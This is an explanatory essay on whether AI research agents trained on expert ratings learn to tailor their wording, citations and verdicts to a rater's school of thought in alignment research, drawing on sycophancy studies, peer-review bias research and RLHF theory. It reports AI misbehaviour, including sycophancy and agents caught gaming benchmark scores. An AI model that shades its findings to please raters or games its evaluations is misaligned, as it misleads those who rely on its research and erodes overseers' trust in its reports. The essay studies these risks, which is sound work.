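# Do AI research agents tailor their work to the rater's school of thought?

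## Research agents, expert raters and schools of thought

An AI research agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that plans a study, runs code, analyses the results and writes them up with little human help. Developers train such agents partly by having a person or another model score their work, then making high-scoring work more likely. When experts do the scoring, their scores reflect their tastes and convictions as well as their knowledge. Language models already tend to shift their answers toward views that a user states or implies. If the experts belong to rival schools of thought, the same tendency could lead an agent to adopt the vocabulary, citations and conclusions that a rater's school prefers. Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, is a natural field in which to look for this tailoring because many of its conclusions cannot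 be checked directly.

### How ratings train an agent

In the simplest arrangement, the agent writes a report, and a rater scores it or chooses between it and a second report on the same question. Experts are slow and expensive, and training needs many scores, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the scores experts would give. The agent then writes several reports per question, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to write reports like the ones that scored higher.

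Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, built a pipeline of this kind. They assembled over 5,000 research questions, generated candidate reports for each, discarded those with evident factual errors or disorganised citations, and kept the best two. At least three experts from a panel of 16 then chose between the two by majority vote. A model learned from these choices to write a rubric for each question, listing criteria with a weight w for each. A judge model gives the report a mark v on every criterion, and the report's score is the weighted average Σwv / Σw. During training, the rubric-writing model earned +1 if its rubric scored the experts' choice above the rejected report and −1 otherwise, with further rewards for format and general quality.

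Agents trained on these scores improved substantially on DeepResearch Bench, where judge models rate reports on comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability. None of these ratings directly measures whether a report's conclusion is correct. Because plainly bad reports are filtered out first, the experts choose between two decent ones, and their taste may well decide which they prefer. Majority votes and rotating panels reduce the influence of one expert's quirks, but they would do little against a leaning that most of the panel shares.

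In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained each idea-writing model on one rater's taste. Two PhD students and three language models each rated 2,000 research ideas; the students used a scale from −2 (dislike) to +2 (like). The researchers fitted a separate reward model to each rater and trained an idea-writing model against it. The reward was the predicted taste score minus penalties for defects such as unsupported claims or a lack of novelty. To stop persuasive prose from earning reward by itself, another model first rewrote each idea in neutral words.

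The reward models did learn the preferences of their own raters. The one fitted to the second student's ratings put pairs of ideas in that student's order 80.0% of the time. The one fitted to the ratings of Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, did so for only 45.8% of the same student's pairs, which is below chance. The idea writers also adapted to their raters. In all six cross-comparisons, each of the three language-model raters preferred ideas from the writer trained on its own ratings. The evidence is weaker for the human raters, who preferred their own writer's idea to one from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 and 17 of 30 pairs. Neither count is far from chance.

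*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) drew its reward from the preferences of a whole research community, inferred from citations, rather than from a single researcher. A school is a group smaller than a community whose members share theoretical and methodological commitments on contested questions. School-specific reward is reward that comes from raters of one school or from a model fitted to their ratings.

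### Why alignment research leans on ratings

Much research can produce a training signal without an expert's opinion, because a proof can be checked or a program run. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a paper's results imply, lack such criteria, and competent experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise; for example, almost anyone can judge whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of the output is systematically flawed.

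Alignment research has an unusual share of hard-to-supervise tasks. Researchers who want a more capable model can train it, run a benchmark and try again, but those who want to know whether a very capable model would do serious harm cannot deploy it in a dangerous setting to find out. Alignment researchers therefore measure proxies, such as honesty tests, deliberately misaligned small models or signals from inside the network, and then judge how far the results carry over. Later experiments exposed physicists' false belief in the luminiferous aether, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that an error in alignment could be exposed by the deployment of a misaligned system. They conclude that human approval does not indicate correctness on hard-to-supervise tasks, so training on approval concentrates an agent's errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. They worry mostly about blind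 spots that reviewers share, but schools of thought add others that vary with the reviewer.

Some alignment research works differently. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to reduce ten known failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model and received a combined score from three to five fixed benchmarks, which was zero if any one of them did not improve. Once the benchmarks were in place, nobody's theoretical loyalties could affect a score. The agents never saw the test examples. On a further benchmark, hidden from them entirely, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. On the seven failures for which experienced human researchers had submitted ideas, the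 best agent method also beat the best human one, though the humans had no chance to revise theirs. Agents tried to game the scores, and the team detected and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs.

Researchers disagree about how much of alignment research can be evaluated with clear measures. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that several areas already have usable measures, and that researchers could refine rubrics for others until they became hard to game. He also reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks after much of a year's work on them. Even in the measurable areas, schools of thought divide over how to interpret the results. A benchmark can show that a method reduced deception in a small model, but someone must still decide what that implies for a model far more capable than any tested so far.

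### Schools in alignment research

The divisions are easy to miss because the groups use the same words. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces how "alignment" differs in motivation and scope between subfields. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found two clusters of opinion, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Schools within alignment research are narrower than these broad attitudes, and three have fairly clear commitments.

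The largest school is iterative and empirical. Its members measure how today's models misbehave, fix what they find and repeat the cycle with each new generation. Leike, a member, states the case fairly in his essay. His team uses automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. By that measure, simple changes to training made successive Claude models markedly better behaved over 2025. He calls the measure very imperfect and accepts that alignment is still in "easy mode" while people can read and understand what models produce. His goal is a model about as good as humans at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take the work further. Arb Research estimated in its 2025 *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* that more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment in some sense. The review summarises the school's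 reasoning as a set of assumptions, including that alignment is "a superficial feature". That wording is the reviewers' own, and it shows how a description can reveal its writer's views.

A second school starts from what a superintelligent system would be like. Its best-known advocates, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, expect a rogue superintelligence unless someone makes a technical breakthrough. Steven Byrnes, who broadly shares the school's pessimism, describes the dispute in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026). He argues that language models get their decency from imitating human text, and that heavy training toward any objective will dilute that decency and make them pursue the objective ruthlessly. He therefore rejects extrapolating from today's models to superintelligence. Agent foundations, a research programme that fits this outlook, tries to define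 concepts such as agency and optimisation mathematically, so that researchers can prove what an aligned system would require. According to Byrnes, almost everyone who works on language models is on the other side of the dispute, so a rating panel recruited without regard to school would probably lean that way.

Members of the third school, guaranteed-safe AI, want systems whose outputs come with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal safety specification, relative to an explicit model of the world. These members would presumably not accept a good experimental record in place of the guarantee.

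A rater's school of thought indicates their likely leaning on a contested question, but individuals sometimes depart from it. For example, Arb Research lists David Dalrymple under guaranteed-safe AI. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026).

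### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm a person's stated or implied view even when evidence or sound judgement points elsewhere. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, credit Ethan Perez and colleagues with introducing it in 2022 as a systematic bias that arises from training on human feedback. Perez's group put short self-descriptions into prompts, such as that of a 38-year-old PhD candidate at MIT, to see how they affected the answers. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) found the behaviour in five leading assistants across four kinds of writing task. It also identified human ratings as a likely cause. People were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, and both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one.

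The term "sycophancy" has since broadened. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and classified the behaviours by whether the model defers to a person's position or flatters the person, and whether it does so openly or subtly. Most of the papers, 44 of them, study models that abandon a correct, checkable answer to match a user's error. Only 16 cover the case closest to a research report, in which a model uses framing, hedging, selective evidence or omission to favour someone's leaning on a debatable matter without endorsing it.

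Ye and colleagues then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, any two were likely to disagree about what counts as sycophancy. On average, the experts rated subtle deference to a person's position (1.20) about as sycophantic as open agreement (1.13). They rated subtle deference to the person, rather than the position, close to neutral (0.14). By this standard, selecting evidence to favour a person's position is about as sycophantic as openly agreeing with it.

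Because sycophancy has different meanings, a model's low score on one kind is weak evidence about another. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested in SycEval, which measures whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which measures validation and framing in personal advice.

### Tailoring and ordinary adaptation

An agent tailors its research when it changes the framing, citations or conclusions because of the rater's perceived school of thought, while the question and evidence stay the same. Tailoring overlaps with subtle sycophancy but takes less to trigger, since the rater may have said nothing about the question and the agent may only be guessing which school the rater belongs to. Tailoring also does not require a false statement. If the evidence supports two defensible conclusions, an agent that chooses between them based on the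 rater is tailoring, even if each version would pass review on its own.

A research agent can tailor a report's wording, citations or conclusions to a rater's school of thought. It can describe the same result in the school's terms and with the school's emphasis, or cite the literature the school trusts and leave out work the school disputes. Tailored conclusions matter most, but wording and citations can have much the same effect, since a reader who sees only sources and terms that favor the school may draw its conclusion even if the report doesn't state it.

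Plenty of adaptation is harmless. An agent that defines "reward model" for a biologist but not for a machine-learning engineer serves both. Experts in Ye's survey rated mirroring a user's communication style near neutral. A personalised idea generator like the one Gu and colleagues built also does what its user asked, since a suggestion for what to study next can suit someone's taste without misleading them. A finding is different because other people will rely on it. One workable test is whether the same reader, given both versions of a report, would form different beliefs about what the evidence supports.

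Sycophancy is not always easy to distinguish from legitimate adaptation to a rater. Batzner and colleagues warn that tests built on user descriptions may confuse personalisation with sycophancy. An expert's opinion can also be evidence, and a sensible agent should sometimes move toward it. Atwell and colleagues (2025), as described by Ye and colleagues, allow for this by defining sycophancy as the part of a shift that exceeds what a rational agent would make on the same information. A rater's specific objection to an experiment may justify a large shift, but the rater's school alone justifies very little because it adds almost no information about the method under test.

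### An invented case

Suppose a research agent tests an oversight method, a way for people or weaker models to check a stronger model's work, and finds that it works on every model available today. In its report, the agent must judge whether this supports confidence in the method when models become much stronger. Its verdict, meaning the conclusion it draws from the results rather than the results themselves, can be yes, mixed or no.

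School A tends to say yes, arguing that each generation of models differs only somewhat from the last, that a method that has worked across several generations has earned some trust, and that researchers can repair it if it starts to fail. School B tends to say no, arguing that every test so far involved models whose work people could check by other means, while the method is meant for models whose work they can't check that way. These descriptions are simplified, and researchers hold many positions in between, but neither argument is foolish. A rater from either school could in good faith mark down the opposing verdict for missing something important.

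An agent that tailors its work would give the two raters different reports on the same experiment. For the School A rater, it would write that the method "holds up across model generations", cite earlier successes with iteration, and give a verdict of yes. For the School B rater, it would write that the method "has not yet faced a model that could defeat it", cite theoretical arguments about superintelligence, and give a verdict of no. An agent that does not tailor its work would give both raters the same one of the three verdicts, for the same reasons.

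Training can produce the first kind of agent only if several conditions hold. Raters must score verdicts they agree with higher than the quality of the work warrants, as studies of peer review suggest some do. The agent must learn from those scores to favor such verdicts, and it must be able to tell or guess the rater's school. This habit must then affect the substance of the research as well as its tone. The evidence covers these conditions separately, often in chat assistants or human reviewers rather than research agents, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests the whole process.

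## How raters favour work from their own school

An agent gains from tailoring its work only if raters score the tailored work higher. The match bonus is the extra score a rater gives work for agreeing with the rater's school, beyond what the rater thinks its quality deserves. Nobody appears to have measured this bonus for research agents, but scientists have long scored one another's manuscripts and grant proposals, much as an expert rater scores an agent's work. Studies of peer review show how much those scores change with a paper's conclusions, its authors' ties to the reviewer and the work it cites.

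### Conclusions

The most direct experiment came out of a 1970s dispute in psychology. Behaviourists used rewards to change behaviour, while their critics argued that rewarding people for an activity could reduce their own interest in it. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 guest reviewers for a journal that championed applied behaviourism to each judge a short manuscript. The manuscript described an invented experiment that gave preschool children toy prizes for solving puzzles, then measured how much they played with the puzzles after the prizes stopped.

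All the reviewers read the same introduction and method, and Mahoney randomly assigned them different versions of the rest. One group saw results that supported the behaviourist view. Another saw the same tables and figure with two labels swapped, so that the results contradicted it. A third group saw no results. The other reviewers saw ambiguous results, with a discussion that argued either for or against the behaviourist view. Mahoney received 67 reviews, 12 to 14 per group, and put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

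| What reviewers saw after the method | Method | Scientific contribution | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results supporting their view | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Results contradicting their view | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Mixed results, discussion supporting their view | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Mixed results, discussion contradicting their view | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Reviewers who disliked the results gave the same method a much lower mark, and they also read more carefully. The manuscript accidentally said that the researchers had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Of the reviewers who disliked the results, 71% pointed this out, compared with only 25% of those who liked them. An agent that reaches a rater's preferred verdict might therefore benefit both from the rater's approval and from the mistakes the rater overlooks.

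The gap in recommendations came mainly from a penalty for disagreement. Reviewers who saw results that agreed with their views were no more generous than those who saw no results (3.2 against 3.4), while those who saw results that contradicted their views were much harsher (1.8). Whether raters penalise disagreement or reward agreement hardly matters for training, because an agent learns from the difference between scores.

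The mixed results are a partial counterexample. When the data were ambiguous, a discussion that took the reviewers' side scored no better than one that didn't. If anything it scored lower, though the difference was not statistically significant. The reviewers apparently judged the data and ignored the discussion's conclusion. But they also scored both versions close to the bottom of the scale, which left little room for a preference to show.

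Reviewers barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.03 on the method and 0.30 on the recommendation, though they had predicted about 0.7 for both. Much of any single score was therefore noise, and the results also affected it.

Mahoney inferred the reviewers' views from their link to a journal, covered one dispute in one field and had few reviewers in each group. He also recruited no critics of rewards, so the experiment can't show whether they would have reversed the scores or whether one set of results looked less plausible to most psychologists. The gap may not all be bias. Someone who has seen rewards work in many studies may reasonably suspect a study in which they backfire. That is a fair reason to doubt the data, but a weaker one to mark down the method, which the reviewer can assess by reading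 it.

### Shared commitments

In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) analysed the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE in 2011 and 2012, a far larger sample, but they had no control over who reviewed what. They scored each recommendation from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept) and used co-authorship to measure how close each reviewer was to a manuscript's authors. A reviewer who had written a paper with one of the authors was at distance 1, a co-author of a co-author was at distance 2, and everyone else was at distance 3 or more.

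Their main regression is S = m + βd + controls + error, where S is a reviewer's score, m is a constant for the manuscript and d is the distance. Because m captures the manuscript's quality, β reflects only differences between reviewers of the same manuscript. Each step closer added about 0.11 points to the score, or 12% of a standard deviation. Without m, the estimate was 0.20 points, which suggests that closer reviewers tended to receive better manuscripts. In a related model, the chance that a reviewer recommended rejection rose from 7.1% for co-authors to 20.4% for the most distant reviewers.

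Reviewers might favour people close to them to help them, because they have similar tastes in what is interesting, or because they belong to the same school and agree on what counts as sound science. Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that schools play a major part. PLOS ONE asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid, which should leave little room for taste, yet its reviewers agreed no more than those at journals that also ask about importance (0.19 on a scale like Mahoney's). The journal accepts about 70% of submissions and has no fixed number of slots, so a reviewer has little to gain from helping a friend. Trials that hid authors' names from reviewers have also produced small and inconsistent effects.

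Their most informative comparison leaves out co-authors. Reviewers at distance 2 in the co-authorship network scored the same manuscript about 0.09 points higher than reviewers farther away, although neither group had much reason to do the authors a favour. Scientific views that diverge gradually across the network would produce this pattern. Neuroscience also has disputes that could sustain separate schools of thought, including one over whether findings in mice carry over to humans. Alignment researchers similarly disagree about whether findings in current models carry over to stronger ones.

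Travis and Collins (1991), as described by Teplitskiy and colleagues, studied committees that awarded physics grants. Members thought it essential to know which camp a referee came from before weighing the referee's report, and one asked for more reports because all the first ones came from a single "mutual admiration society". In a case study of continental drift, Solomon (1992) found that geologists knew the same quantitative evidence but trusted it to different degrees, depending on which part of the world they studied.

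Teplitskiy and colleagues call their own arguments "only suggestive", with good reason. They measured who had written papers with whom, but never asked reviewers what they believed. They also had no independent measure of quality, so they could not tell whether close reviewers were too kind or distant ones too harsh. Manuscript authors had nominated more than half of the reviewers at distance 1, presumably choosing people they expected to like the work, and the regression did not control for this. Distance and the other reviewer characteristics together explained less than 1% of the variation between scores for the same manuscript.

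If favours caused the PLOS ONE effect, an AI agent could hardly benefit from it, because an agent has no career to help and no former co-authors on the panel. But an agent could benefit if the cause was shared commitments, by writing as though it held the same ones as the rater.

### Citations and wording

*Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a reviewer gives higher scores to papers that cite the reviewer's own work. The study covered 1,314 papers and 1,717 reviewers from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference, and EC 2021, a conference on economics and computation. Neither conference told reviewers who had written a paper.

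The researchers kept only papers with at least one reviewer whose work the paper cited and at least one whose work it did not. Papers that cite a reviewer may be more relevant to the conference, so the researchers compared cited and uncited reviewers of the same paper, which also controls for its quality. Because cited reviewers may know the subject better, they adjusted for each reviewer's expertise, seniority and stated interest in reviewing the paper.

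That left the possibility that a paper had wrongly ignored a reviewer's relevant work. Scores could then differ without any bias, because that reviewer could fairly mark the paper down while others might not notice the omission. EC's review form had a question about missing references, and reviewers flagged them in 110 of the cases under study. The team read all 110, found only three in which a reviewer fairly complained that their own work was missing, and dropped those papers.

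At EC, citing a reviewer's work raised that reviewer's score by 0.23 points on a 5-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.40. At ICML the estimate was 0.16 on a 6-point scale. A stricter analysis, which matched reviewers of the same paper on all the other characteristics, gave 0.42, but only 60 ICML papers qualified for it. The team calculated that one extra point from one reviewer moves a paper up the ranking by 11% on average. By simple proportion, the EC effect would move a paper up by two or three per cent.

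The design doesn't fully separate reviewers' pleasure at being cited from their agreement with the work. Authors tend to cite people whose approach they share, so the estimate may include some of the preference that Teplitskiy and colleagues attribute to schools. The study also concerns citations of the reviewer's own papers, while an agent may know only the rater's school. In a small research community the difference may be slight, since raters may have written much of the school's standard literature.

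Human authors already add citations because they believe it helps. In a survey by Fong and Wilhite (2017) that Stelmakh and colleagues describe, over 40% of authors said they would add non-critical references to a submission if the journal had a reputation for asking for them. For grant proposals, the figure was 15%.

There is much less evidence on wording. Kousha and Thelwall (2022) report in their review, *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment*, that articles whose titles contain words unusual for their field tend to attract fewer citations. Readers may prefer their own vocabulary, but unusual words may also indicate a niche topic with fewer potential readers, and citations are not ratings. An experiment would need to give raters the same findings in the vocabulary of two schools. Until someone runs one, the idea that raters favour their own school's vocabulary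 remains a plausible guess.

### Expertise and bias in close raters

Raters who share an author's field also understand the work better, so their higher scores may be partly deserved. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, tried to separate this expertise from bias at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score grant applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

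In the 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li modelled a committee that should fund an application if its expected quality exceeds U, the value of using the money elsewhere. A reviewer from the applicant's area can judge quality more accurately but also gains a private benefit B if the application succeeds, and so recommends it whenever its expected quality exceeds U − B. The reviewer's expertise helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones, while bias raises the chances of both. In the model, the committee stops listening to the reviewer if B is too large, but a training process has no such safeguard unless its designers add one.

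To test this, Li took applicants whose work equally many people on the committee had cited, and checked whether those with more permanent members among these reviewers did better. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones. Li's draft covered almost 100,000 applications. Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1% in the draft, and by 2.2% in the published paper, according to Teplitskiy and colleagues.

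Close reviewers were also better judges. The published abstract concludes that the benefits of their expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from their bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports that excluding them would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%. Li measured quality by the publications related to each application, funded or not, and the citations they later received. This measure works less well where schools compete, because citations also reflect how many people belong to a school. Alignment research has no later measure of quality that all its schools would accept.

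Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found the opposite: evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. At a US medical school, they randomly assigned 15 of 150 short research proposals on endocrine-related disease to each of 142 evaluators. Neither side knew the other's identity, and evaluators worked alone. They measured how far each proposal was from an evaluator's field by comparing its subject keywords with those of the evaluator's publications.

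Evaluators were harder on proposals closer to their own work. On a 10-point scale, the closest proposals scored about one point lower than the farthest, or 0.86 lower after adjusting for how generous each evaluator was. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that closeness itself lowered the scores. Boudreau and colleagues think this happened because specialists notice more problems than outsiders do. They rejected self-interest, partly because scores changed steadily with distance instead of dropping sharply for the closest rivals.

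The two findings are compatible. NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications together, while the medical school's evaluators did neither. More importantly, keywords record what people study but are a poor guide to which theory they favour. Two specialists in the same disease may belong to rival schools. A reviewer could therefore be strict about work in their own area, but less so when it supports their own school.

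Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, those that combined keywords in ways rarely or never seen in earlier literature. This result is less certain, because the researchers could not assign novelty at random and very novel ideas may be worse on average. But if evaluators did underrate unfamiliar work, agents would gain by staying within an established approach even when raters had no loyalty to a school.

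Raters close to a school may favour the conclusions of an agent that tries to please that school, but they are also the people most likely to notice that it has misused a concept or misread one of the school's papers. Superficial imitation could therefore lower an agent's ratings more than it raises them. This protection against tailoring should weaken as agents improve at research, because experts will have fewer mistakes to find.

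### The likely size of the match bonus

The studies used different scales, so the table gives each difference as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest possible score.

| Study | Comparison | Difference in score | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahoney | Results support rather than contradict the reviewer's view | +1.4 on 0–6 | 23% |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Reviewer one step closer to the authors | +0.11 on 1–4 | 4% |
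| Stelmakh and colleagues, EC | Paper cites the reviewer | +0.23 on a 5-point scale | 6% |
| Stelmakh and colleagues, ICML | Paper cites the reviewer | +0.16 on a 6-point scale | 3% |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Proposal closest to the evaluator's field rather than farthest from it | −0.9 to −1.1 on 1–10 | −10% to −12% |

Each of these figures mixes the effect of agreement with the effects of expertise, flattery or reasonable doubt. They suggest that raters score work resembling their own higher by a few per cent of the scale, and possibly penalise results that contradict their school much more heavily. The penalty estimate is less reliable because it comes from 26 reviewers, and small experiments that reach statistical significance tend to overstate their effects.

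A difference of a few per cent can decide which of two decent reports wins, as in the pipeline that Lv and colleagues built. A shared preference remains a problem even though raters agree poorly, because averaging thousands of ratings cancels out only their random differences.

The size of this bonus among alignment raters is unknown. Nobody appears to have given members of rival alignment schools reports that were identical except for opposite verdicts, as Mahoney roughly did with reviewers from only one camp. There is reason to expect a larger bonus than in neuroscience, where PLOS ONE reviewers could at least compare a method with their field's usual standards. In the invented oversight-method example, raters would have no accepted standard for judging the verdict.

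There are also reasons to expect an agent to gain less by tailoring its verdict to the rater's school. Mahoney's reviewers did not rate a paper with ambiguous data higher when its discussion section favoured their view, and careful alignment raters might likewise score the experiment and disregard the verdict. Mahoney's behaviourists also all thought the topic relevant, whatever the results, whereas some alignment raters may object to the research question itself. A researcher in agent foundations, for example, might give low marks to any experiment on current models, and an agent would then gain more by choosing a different project than by changing its verdict.

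Even less is known about AI raters. Gu and colleagues trained reward models that learned individual raters' preferences, so a model trained on one school's scores would probably learn some of that school's preferences too. It is less clear whether a general-purpose language model, used as a judge without such training, favours one alignment school. That would depend partly on how much of each school's writing was in its training data and on how its developers trained it to judge research.

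## How biased ratings train an agent to tailor

Training can turn a match bonus of a few per cent into a much larger change in what an agent writes. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the conditions under which training on human ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model agree with people more often. Their mathematics concerns chat assistants, but it also applies to schools of thought with one added term.

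### How training amplifies a habit

Before training on ratings, a model gives answer y to prompt x with some probability π_base(y | x), its base policy. Training looks for a new policy that earns a high reward r(x, y) while staying close to the base policy. A number β, the optimisation pressure, sets how far the developer lets the model drift in exchange for reward. The best policy under this trade-off is

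π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

where Z scales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Real training algorithms only approximate this formula.

Let g equal 1 if an answer shows some behaviour, such as endorsing the user's mistake, and 0 if it does not. Shapira and colleagues' first theorem gives the change in how often the behaviour occurs:

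change in frequency = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance is over the base policy's answers, and it is positive when answers that show the behaviour have a higher average weight than the rest. A behaviour therefore spreads exactly when it is overrepresented among the base model's high-reward answers. In this idealised picture, training cannot produce an answer that the base model never gives.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the same change equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where p is the base frequency of the behaviour, m₁ is the average weight of answers that show it, and m₀ is the average weight of those that don't. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and close to zero when p is near zero or one. Training can therefore shift a contested verdict that varies from answer to answer much more easily than a fact the model states almost every time.

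When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is roughly β × Cov(g, r). The direction of the change then depends only on whether answers with the behaviour earn a higher average reward than answers without it. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these two averages the mean reward gap.

Under stronger pressure, the type of answer with the higher average score can become less common, because exponential weights favour the very highest scores. Suppose every answer that agrees with the user earns 1, while answers that correct the user earn 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Correction averages 0.3, so light training makes agreement more common, even at β = 0.5. By β = 1 the rare excellent corrections carry enough weight that agreement declines. Honest reports could benefit in the same way, but only if some of them impress a hostile rater more than any flattering report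 does.

### How raters' preferences enter the reward

If a proof checker or a test suite supplies the reward, a gap in favour of wrong answers is a mistake in the checker. If people supply it, Shapira and colleagues argue, the gap reflects what those people prefer. Their analysis follows the usual way of fitting a reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

chance that raters prefer y to y′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

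Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose one over the other. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias, B, as the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. If the model describes the raters exactly, agreeing answers earn more reward on average if and only if B is positive. If the model fits only roughly, B must exceed a margin to guarantee this, and the margin grows with the reward model's average error on such pairs.

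B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 5% are so clumsy that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Raters then choose agreement 57% of the time, yet B is slightly negative (−0.08) because the clumsy answers lose so heavily. Light training on these preferences would reduce agreement, which supports the earlier point that a crude imitation of a school can hurt an agent more than it helps. But even modest training pressure shifts weight to the competent agreeing answers, and agreement increases again.

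Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's view. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the second cause, which they call self-agreement, is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers. If they are right, this bias is a particular risk for research agents, because the expert who commissions a study is often the obvious person to judge the report.

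The team tested how often reward models favour agreement, using trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions from an existing test of sycophancy. In each prompt, the user either suggested an answer or challenged the model's first reply by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three openly available reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user scored higher on average than those written to be accurate.

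The team then checked whether the gap predicts behaviour. They drew N answers from a different model and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less often on the others. That model was also more sycophantic after full training on ratings than before it.

On most prompts the reward favoured the truth, which is somewhat reassuring for questions with a known answer. The 30–40% figure may be too high or too low, because the reward models were small by current standards and the two sets of instructions could have produced different tones. A reward model may score an encouraging tone higher whatever the content. Gaps in favour of agreement might be more common on contested verdicts, which have no correct answer that all raters would recognise, but nobody seems to have measured them.

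### A reward with a match bonus

Shapira and colleagues study agreement with a belief that the user has revealed. Extending their formula to schools of thought requires a reward that depends on who is rating. The version here is an illustration with invented numbers, and it does not come from their paper:

reward = perceived quality + match bonus

The agent in the earlier example found that an oversight method works on every model available today. Suppose "mixed" is the accurate verdict on whether the result carries over to much stronger models. Raters give "mixed" a perceived quality of 1.0, and they give "yes" and "no" 0.7 each because they notice some overreach in both. The match bonus is +0.5 for a verdict that agrees with the rater's school, −0.5 for one that opposes it and 0 for "mixed". A School A rater, who leans toward "yes", therefore gives "yes" 1.2, "mixed" 1.0 and "no" 0.2.

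Before training, the agent writes "yes" in 25% of its reports, "mixed" in 50% and "no" in 25%. With β = 5, the weights are exp(6) ≈ 403 for "yes", exp(5) ≈ 148 for "mixed" and exp(1) ≈ 2.7 for "no". Multiplying each weight by its starting share gives 100.9, 74.2 and 0.7, which sum to 175.7. After training, the agent writes "yes" in 100.9 / 175.7, or about 57%, of its reports.

The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions about School A raters. In the rows where raters miss the overreach, all three verdicts have a perceived quality of 1.0.

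| Raters | Yes | Mixed | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| No match bonus, overreach noticed | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| Bonus of 0.5, overreach noticed | 57% | 42% | under 1% |
| Bonus of 0.5, overreach missed | 85% | 14% | under 1% |
| Bonus of 0.1, overreach noticed | 15% | 80% | 5% |
| Bonus of 0.1, overreach missed | 39% | 47% | 14% |

Training with raters who give no match bonus makes the agent more accurate. With a bonus of 0.5, the agent gives the accurate verdict less often than it did before training. A School B rater with the opposite leaning would produce the opposite result, with "no" at 57%.

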